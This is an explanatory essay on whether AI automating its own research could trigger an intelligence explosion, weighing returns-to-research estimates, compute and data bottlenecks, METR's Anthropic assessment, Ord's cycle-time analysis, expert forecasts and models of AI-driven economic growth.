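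Starting speed matters at least as much as acceleration in the short run. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, the 15 years would shrink to 15 months. Eth and Davidson think a month is plausible once AI does all the research, because a developer could run the equivalent of a very large number of human researchers. With returns of 0.7, progress would then slow, but they calculate that doublings of 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days would still make software about thirty times better in under a year. With returns of 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

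These figures leave out duplicated effort, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge. This is equivalent to setting λ to 1 in Jones's equation. Duplication brings every path closer to steady exponential growth, even if the returns stay the same. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ−β. For example, with returns of 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the doublings take about nine years in total if λ is 1, and 15 if λ is 0.6.

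### Are a thousand copies worth a thousand researchers?

Setting L equal to C·A assumes that doubling the number of copies of an AI researcher doubles the research labour. A reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper objected that human colleagues bring different ideas and training, while the copies are identical, so five copies of a chatbot won't produce ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imaginary machine-learning researcher, Ava, could work on separate tasks and learn different things, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a whole company of Avas would share the same blind spots.

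Suppose the amount of labour is (C·A)^γ, where γ (gamma) is below 1 if the sameness of the copies makes each extra one add less than the last. The condition for acceleration then changes from λ > β to λγ > β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the loop accelerates only if γ is above about 0.83. Kirk-Giannini is confident that γ is approximately 1, but in this example a fairly modest loss from sameness would prevent acceleration.

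*Lossy self-improvement* (2026) makes a related argument from how AI development works in practice: the more compute and agents a laboratory applies to a problem, the more repetition and loss it gets. This would mean a low λ in Jones's equation. The article forecasts that AI will become central to its own development while progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

Other simplifications make the model too conservative. Ord points out that when A stands for efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Real developers could also make each AI researcher smarter, and would presumably do so when that was more useful than running more of them. He therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound.

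Ord also shows that the dramatic result depends partly on the form of the equation. Raising A to a fixed power rules out growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. If each AI researcher's contribution instead rises only with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from each other, then the speed is proportional to A·log A, and growth overtakes every exponential curve without ever becoming singular.

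### What the past says about returns

Nobody can yet measure the returns to research done entirely by AI, so Eth and Davidson estimated them from periods when people did the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Much of their evidence comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which studied five kinds of software. A central estimate above 1 would mean the loop accelerates if AI takes over the research and nothing else changes.

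| Field | Central estimate of returns | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and those programs rarely use the neural networks behind modern AI. Chess has the best data of the five, and its estimate is below 1, but the chess program is also a poor stand-in for a language model. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition.

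They then adjust the returns upwards for two reasons. Gains from post-training multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and new capabilities may add more than efficiency figures capture. They think each could raise the returns by up to a factor of two. Their best guess is that the returns are between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty in both directions. The upper part of this range depends heavily on the adjustments, which are supported by much less evidence than the estimates in the table. The post-training adjustment draws on an informal estimate by Anthropic.

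Computer chips give some support to the optimists, although Thorstad uses them as a leading example of diminishing returns. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times. At that steady pace, an eighteenfold fall in research productivity means that research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives returns of about 5, and Eth and Davidson cite estimates for hardware of 5 to 7. An eighteenfold fall in productivity is therefore compatible with returns well above the threshold for an explosion. The chip industry had no such explosion because chips did not do the research needed to improve them.

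*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, has default values equivalent to λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which give returns of 1.25, close to the threshold of 1. Each doubling would then be only about 5% shorter than the last. It also allows for roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in β, which is more than enough to put the returns on either side of the threshold.

The historical estimates have several weaknesses and are compatible with both an explosion and a fizzle. Counting researchers ignores changes in their ability. Erdil and colleagues warn that the simplest method, dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, probably overstates returns substantially for chess. Compute for experiments was also growing throughout, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the additional compute. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate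 Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes the persistent disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

Even if returns are above 1 now, they must fall eventually, because a fixed stock of computers can't support unlimited capability. Eth and Davidson expect this limit to be a long way off. They put the computation in a human brain from birth to productive adulthood at about 10^24 operations, roughly a hundredth of what the largest AI training runs were using when they wrote. If that is right, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning. The comparison rests on a very uncertain estimate of what the brain computes, and it shows only that there is room for improvement, not how hard the improvements would be to find.

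### How strong the loop is now

Estimates of the returns to research describe what would happen after AI had taken over the work. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the current loop, which still includes people. They calculate its strength by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from higher algorithmic efficiency. If the product is greater than 1, AI progress sustains its own acceleration.

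They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On past trends, tripling the compute used to train a model adds about seven points to its score, and they assume that tripling efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

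They had almost no direct evidence of how much each point raises research productivity, so they made a rough estimate from past gains. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in 2026, which works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop would be a bit more than half as strong as it needs to be. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times.

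Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself and would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the disagreement is probably less about the threshold than about how much AI now adds to research. The 9% figure is based on the assumptions that the staff survey is accurate and that a gain in people's productivity is an equal gain in all research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that both assumptions are generous.

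Allowing for the share of research spending that goes on staff reduces the fourfold gain to about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger to reach the threshold. If the true productivity gain is twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the gain is about 1.4% per point and the loop would have to be about eleven times stronger. Together, these corrections give results very close to Naam's range, whether or not he made the same ones. Both are sensible, so the loop of mid-2026 was probably well short of the threshold.

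The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but that rate is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth when all kinds of software improvement are included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough but a gain of 3% would not. Another estimate they list, of 2.5-fold growth at the largest scales, would raise the threshold to about 18%.

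The gain per point may also be rising, which an average over 16 points would not show. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the second doubling in the fourfold gain came within the last four points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, above the threshold even before correcting for staff's share of spending. Naam, too, says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

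The loop could also be weak today but become stronger after full automation. People still supply much of the research effort, and their numbers don't rise when a better model comes out. If AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency would double the labour available, as in Ord's equation, and the loop's strength would depend only on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate those returns at 1, which, taken literally, would put a fully automated loop exactly on the border between speeding up and slowing down. This doesn't account for smarter AI researchers or a shortage of compute to run their experiments.

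## What could slow or stop the loop

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still be limited by its computing power. Researchers usually have to train models with a new method to find out whether it works, and on a fixed stock of chips the extra researchers would soon be waiting for the same machines. The condition λ > β does not account for this limit. Cunningham and colleagues name four inputs that could run short: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running models and compute for training them. A shortage of any of these would weaken the loop by reducing how much a better model speeds up research.

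### Compute for experiments

How much a shortage of experiments matters depends on how well thinking can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for scarce compute, for example because researchers choose their experiments better. If σ is below 1, the available compute caps total research effort, however much labour the laboratory adds. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. Total effort then rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, almost doubles if σ is 0.5, and doesn't rise at all if σ is zero.

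Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two estimates of σ (the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour), 2.58 and roughly zero. The first is based on 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more strongly companies shifted towards compute as its relative price fell, the higher σ must be.

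They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Better algorithms don't raise the number either, because they make the experiments and the largest model more efficient by the same factor. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

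The two answers have opposite implications for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still λ > β. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research spending must exceed β. With λ at 0.6 and a share of one third, β would have to be below 0.2 instead of 0.6.

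The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no company-by-company figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the frontier-experiments version, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. If the raw-compute version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it did. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell below 1, to 0.89.

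All these data also come from companies that employed people, and AI researchers might become much better at learning from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were informative enough, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the resources needed for one full-size test. The bottleneck would ease as this skill improved.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence from inside a laboratory, based on a small team's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on the company's capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had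 not caused this, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

If experiments strictly limited research, AI that did researchers' work should have made little difference to the pace. METR's finding therefore counts against a σ of zero, unless people were the scarcer input until now. In that case, compute could still become the limit later. The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of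 bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

### Work that AI can't do

People can be a bottleneck too, if research includes tasks that AI can't yet perform. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency gives a laboratory more AI labour from the same compute, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Only greater capability can ease the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. If people's share of the work shrinks from a tenth to a twentieth, for example, the greatest possible speed-up rises from tenfold to twentyfold. The model covers only whether AI can replace human labour and deliberately leaves out shortages of compute.

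The growth in AI-written code is a rough test of how strict this bottleneck is. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, speeding up coding can only increase even the output of code by a limited amount. For example, if engineers spend half their time coding and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, their output would at most double if coding took no time. Anthropic's engineers, however, were adding eight times as many lines. Either the mix isn't fixed or much of the extra code is worth little, and Anthropic's own caution about the figure suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

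### Compute for training

Some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If most algorithmic progress is like this, AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would make less progress than past trends suggest.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. This is the eight-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson cite. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested themselves.

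Scale explains much of the gap. The biggest change in that period was from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. At a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a higher level, 29 times less. Extrapolating to a typical 2023 training budget gives a 352-fold advantage. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

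Most of that gain would not have appeared if training budgets had stayed small. This strengthens the suspicion that historical estimates of the returns to research are too high for a laboratory with fixed hardware. The measured rate also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with one further improvement that makes each twice as efficient as a plain transformer. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over plain transformers stays twofold.

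This also makes it less likely that small experiments will be enough. An algorithm that works very well at full scale may look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the one it should replace, so a laboratory short of compute might never discover it.

The extrapolation is long, though. The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and small errors in the measured trends grow large when the trends are extended that far. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become a major source of progress.

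Recent evidence from Anthropic points the other way. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

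Kaplan compared capability with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

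The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while pretraining loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining but scored lower than o3. Kaplan attributes gains like this to reinforcement learning. If a point here equals a point on Epoch AI's index, where tripling training compute adds about seven points, the 22-point gain is what roughly thirty times more compute would add.

Kaplan and Gundlach's team contradict each other less than it seems, because they describe different years and different stages of training. A run of 10^26 operations uses nearly 8,000 times the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, so Anthropic already works at a scale where algorithms that need a lot of compute are useful. Kaplan's figures show that the frontier can advance without ever-larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects more of this as AI takes over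 algorithmic research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the experiments that lead to a training run can use a lot of it even when the run itself uses fairly little.

### Data

A model can't learn what is missing from its training. Ord notes that existing data lacks a lot of information, especially about context and things people know but don't put into words. Much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is right. In domains without such a check, performance may level off no matter how much compute a laboratory has.

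Selecting better training text helps, but the known gains are limited. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the creators of one newer dataset reported a tenfold gain. Data selection may still yield larger gains, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test it themselves and describe its effects at larger scales as an open research area.

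The usual reply is that AI can produce its own training data by filtering text, writing new problems and generating many attempts at solving them. This works best where a program can check the results, as it can in much of AI research. For example, a program can measure whether a training run got faster. The loop could therefore continue in AI research while AI fell behind in work with no clear measure of success. We can't learn much about this from METR's estimate for Anthropic because, as Lorica points out, most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

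### Running out of easy improvements

β already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but in Jones's equation they do so smoothly. Real progress could be much lumpier. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the compute on their own, and they overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined model achieved only 7.9-fold. An AI system that was good at small adjustments but couldn't invent the next transformer might run through the available adjustments quickly and then stall.

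OpenAI's record suggests that a method can start improving again after it seems exhausted. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the test data was limited.

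New methods can make progress accelerate even without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Those models were a major advance, but another may not arrive when they stop improving. AI systems that do research could make such advances more frequent. It isn't yet known whether they would be frequent enough to keep progress accelerating, because nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory.

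### Improvement comes in cycles

Even with enough compute, data and ideas, a successor takes time to build. Ord points out that the loop moves in steps. An AI system helps to design its successor, the developer trains and tests it, and only then can the successor start work on the next one. Jones's equation instead treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Ord calls the length of the cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It can be seconds for a change to the program around a model, months for a better pretraining method, and decades for a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

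Singular growth, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, is impossible if each cycle of improvement takes a fixed amount of time, because only a finite number of cycles can happen in that period, however large the gain from each. Suppose capability starts at 1 and improves at a speed equal to its own square. If it improves continuously, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each cycle takes one unit, it has only doubled by then. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and is above three million after five cycles. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential curve, but capability is still finite on every date.

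Singular growth requires infinitely many cycles to fit. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle. Ord proves that growth is singular if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level as the cycles continue.

He names the condition on the sum after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps. Cycles can shrink towards zero and still fail this condition. If the nth cycle takes 12/n months, the total time increases without limit, and even a huge gain per cycle can't make up for that. The condition on capability is much easier to meet, because gains of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on also add up without limit.

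In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a model that meets both conditions. In it, computing speed at first doubles every two years, and AI takes over the work of continuing this trend. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

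Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that the speed doesn't have to double with each generation. It could rise with the square of the number of generations, though a rise in proportion to that number would be too slow, for the same reason that the 12/n series is. Neither model accounts for the growing effort and investment that faster chips have required, or for the minimum time needed to manufacture them.

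A minimum cycle length would make growth exponential instead of letting capability become infinite in a finite time. Suppose cycles take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and each makes AI 1.5 times as capable. Without a minimum, infinitely many cycles would fit into one year, and capability would become infinite. If no cycle can take less than a month, the fourth and every later cycle take a month each. At the end of the first year, AI is only about five times as capable as at the start. After that, 12 cycles a year multiply its capability by 1.5 to the power 12, or about 130. That is still enormous, but the growth rate no longer rises.

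Ord considers such a minimum very likely, so he treats faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the ordinary case, though it is a narrow exception in continuous models. Such growth occurs whenever the percentage gain per cycle rises with capability, even if the cycles never get shorter. If the percentage gain stays the same, as in the example, growth is faster than exponential only while the cycles keep getting shorter.

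Laboratories run many loops at once, and a better tool can help researchers before the next model is ready, so real progress is smoother than in the example. But the shortest loops affect only a small part of the process, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

Generation times are rarely public, and Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report them. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, perhaps one or two months apart. These gaps may not be full generation times, because a model can be well into training before its predecessor has contributed anything.

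### When infinity depends on the measure

A singularity on a graph may only mean that a system has reached 100% on something. Suppose an AI system's error rate on a set of tasks falls from 4% to 3%, 2%, 1% and finally zero, at equal intervals. Its success rate rises in a straight line from 96% to 100%, but the average number of tasks between errors goes from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, and then to infinity, although nothing impossible has happened.

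METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI ability based on how long tasks take people, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between errors. An AI that completed every task of the kinds tested perfectly could have an infinite time horizon but might still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work. Similarly, even if efficiency gains made AI labour unlimited, it would not necessarily be good at tasks whose results no program can check.

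A change of scale affects whether growth is singular only if it turns an unlimited range into a limited one. Taking logarithms doesn't do this, because if capability goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into a straight line, so whether growth is faster than exponential does depend on the scale. Lewis's objection that capability has no proper units therefore makes claims about the shape of the curve unreliable, but it applies to claims about a singularity only when the new scale limits the range.

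### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases if each cycle multiplies capability by about the same factor. At the start, people do the research and progress is exponential. AI then shortens the cycles, so progress becomes faster than exponential. When the cycles can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

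The ceiling on self-improvement could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. It might come from the limitations of silicon chips or neural networks, missing training data, or a flaw in the system that started the process. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts about the world.

Measurements taken during the process can't reliably show where it will end. A laboratory that has doubled its pace may be in the phase when cycles are getting shorter, or it may have made a one-time move to a higher steady rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic is compatible with both. An elasticity above 1 over some range is limited evidence that growth will keep accelerating, because the elasticity can change later.

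None of this makes the process safe. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, even with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress at human speed into each year.

### Dated forecasts

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" predicted the acceleration of AI R&D and its effects on society. The questions were conditional on hypothetical results in tests of AI's research ability. This is a sensible way to learn whether people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow from it. But the answers depend on the tests being good guides to real research, and 18 people are too few to give a precise probability.

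In 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. Full automation would require AI to choose research directions as well as do the research, and people still did most of the choosing in 2026. Because the forecast covers only who does the work, it could come true even if a shortage of compute then kept progress from accelerating.

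The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed down a great deal. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given automated research only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

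Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast assumes that the speed-up is real and will continue. The group has also changed its dates for other reasons. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that revisions to its model since April 2025 shifted its median date for fully automated coding by roughly three to five years and had a larger effect than new evidence.

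Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, is much less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Expecting full automation that late means assuming that at least one serious bottleneck will probably last into the 2030s, while the AI Futures Project's forecast can be right only if AI research gets past every such bottleneck within about a year.

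## How self-improving AI could speed up economic growth

Income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate since 1870, even though the country now puts far more effort into research. If that extra research didn't speed up growth, it isn't obvious why extra research by AI would.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared US economic growth with research effort decade by decade. They measured growth by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and equipment used, and effort by the number of skilled workers that research spending could have hired. Since the 1930s, effort had risen 23-fold, but the growth that each unit of effort produced had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

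Much of that fall comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, which would have cut growth per unit of effort 23-fold even if growth had stayed constant. The slowdown in growth accounts for less than a factor of two. The result therefore depends heavily on the measure of effort, which is broad enough to include spending on music, books and films. But the same team also found declines in research productivity for chips, most crops and several diseases, and in most of the listed companies they studied.

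The cause is less certain. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have shifted towards research that only defends their market position. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes their conclusion that ideas have become harder to find.

The equation with λ for duplicated effort and β for the growing difficulty of finding ideas was an early attempt to explain the same record. In many models of the time, more researchers meant permanently faster growth. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that data from industrial countries contradicted this. In Jones's version, long-run productivity growth equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ/β. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the whole American economy. If λ is 1, effort growing at 4.3% a year supports productivity growth of about 1.3% a year. Effort can't outgrow the population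 forever, so long-run growth depends on population growth.

In this model, doubling the share of people who do research would still speed up productivity growth, but only for a while. Productivity would end up about 23% higher than it would otherwise have been, and its growth would return to the old rate. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over three quarters of a percent. Some of the growth in that period may therefore have been temporary.

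### When more output meant more people

Steady growth is fairly recent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that growth accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, labour could accumulate along with capital and technology because a more productive economy could feed more people.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models how population and technology can speed up each other's growth. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so a larger population produces more ideas for everyone. If technology also limits how many people can survive, better ideas lead to more people, who have more ideas. In the model, the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. A population of 100 million that took 1,000 years to double would double again in 500 years and then in 250. This is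 singular growth, in which population would become infinite in a finite time.

Kremer found that this fitted most of history. He also compared societies that had no possible technological contact with one another, and found that those with larger populations at the start had faster technological change and population growth. The comparison is more persuasive evidence, because a trend in world population could have many causes and the figures for early world population are very rough.

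The loop stopped when people in richer countries began having fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Higher output still paid for more machines, but it no longer led to more people to work with them and have ideas. The main economic argument for explosive growth is that AI could restart the loop. Extra income can buy more chips and robots, and if these can do what people do, the supply of labour can again grow with output, much faster than when each new worker took about twenty years to grow up.

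The economist Robin Hanson (2000) read the historical record differently, as a sequence of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Each grew at its own steady exponential rate, roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If that pattern continued, a new kind of economy might double its output in days or weeks. But two transitions are too few to support a confident extrapolation, and some of the data are themselves extrapolations. Hanson relied on estimates of world output by Brad De Long, who filled a gap in them using a simple relation between population growth and income per person that held from about 1850 to 1950. Kremer's account is more useful for thinking about AI because it includes a mechanism, so we can ask whether AI would restore it.

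### Machines that do the work

Machines have been taking over human work since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth in rich countries has not accelerated in recent generations. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which automation can continue without speeding up growth. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) sets out a simple version. In this version, production consists of many tasks. Machines can do a share b of them, only people can do the rest, and extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another. As engineers automate more tasks, workers concentrate on the ones that remain.

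Suppose machines are abundant and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output is then proportional to L/(1−b)², where L is the amount of human labour and b is the share of tasks that are automated. Automating half of the remaining human tasks quadruples output, because half as many tasks limit production and each gets twice as much labour. If engineers automate 1% of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2% a year. Continual automation can therefore produce the steady growth that rich countries have had.

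Growth leaves this path when machines can replace people throughout production. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, output is AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, A is roughly the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year, L is the amount of labour, and B is its productivity. People still add to output, but a shortage of people no longer limits it. If the owners keep reinvesting a fixed share of output, the economy grows exponentially even without new technology. If A also keeps rising, so does the growth rate. Leaving wear and tear aside, if A rises by 2% a year, the growth rate doubles about every 35 years. Output then eventually outgrows any exponential curve, though it always stays finite.

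Trammell and Korinek report Korinek and Donghyun Suh's finding that faster growth can begin before machines can do everything. If automation advances faster than investment, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do. People still do some of those tasks, so an extra machine can directly take the place of an extra worker.

It can also begin without a breakthrough that makes machines cheap. In another of the survey's models, capital is either equipment for workers or robots that replace them. If equipment's exponent in production is one third, robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that does one worker's job. If that robot costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 per worker. Ordinary growth raises capital per worker and wages, so it eventually makes even expensive robots profitable. The model assumes that someone can build such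 a robot at some price, and that this price does not rise with wages.

### A jump, a higher rate or acceleration

Forecasts of "faster growth" can refer to very different futures. AI might raise output once, after which the economy returns to its previous growth rate. It might also raise the growth rate permanently, or make the growth rate keep rising.

A one-time rise in productivity and a permanent rise in the growth rate can look the same for years. Suppose an economy is growing at 2% a year, and AI makes it 25% more productive over three years. It will grow at about 10% a year during that period, just as it would if its growth rate had permanently risen to 10%. But over the next 20 years, an economy growing at 2% becomes about 50% larger, while one growing at 10% becomes nearly seven times as large. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario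 in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. That is far beyond most economists' estimates, but either kind of growth could produce it.

Limited natural resources could stop growth from accelerating indefinitely and leave it at a permanently higher rate. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if land and other fixed resources receive a constant share of income, long-run output growth equals total factor productivity growth divided by that share. Labour is also scarce at present, and labour and fixed resources together receive about two thirds of income. With productivity growing at 1.5% a year, output per person therefore grows by about 2.25% a year. If machines could do all the work, only natural resources would be fixed. Their share of income is below 5%, and at 5% the same productivity growth would make output grow by 30% a year.

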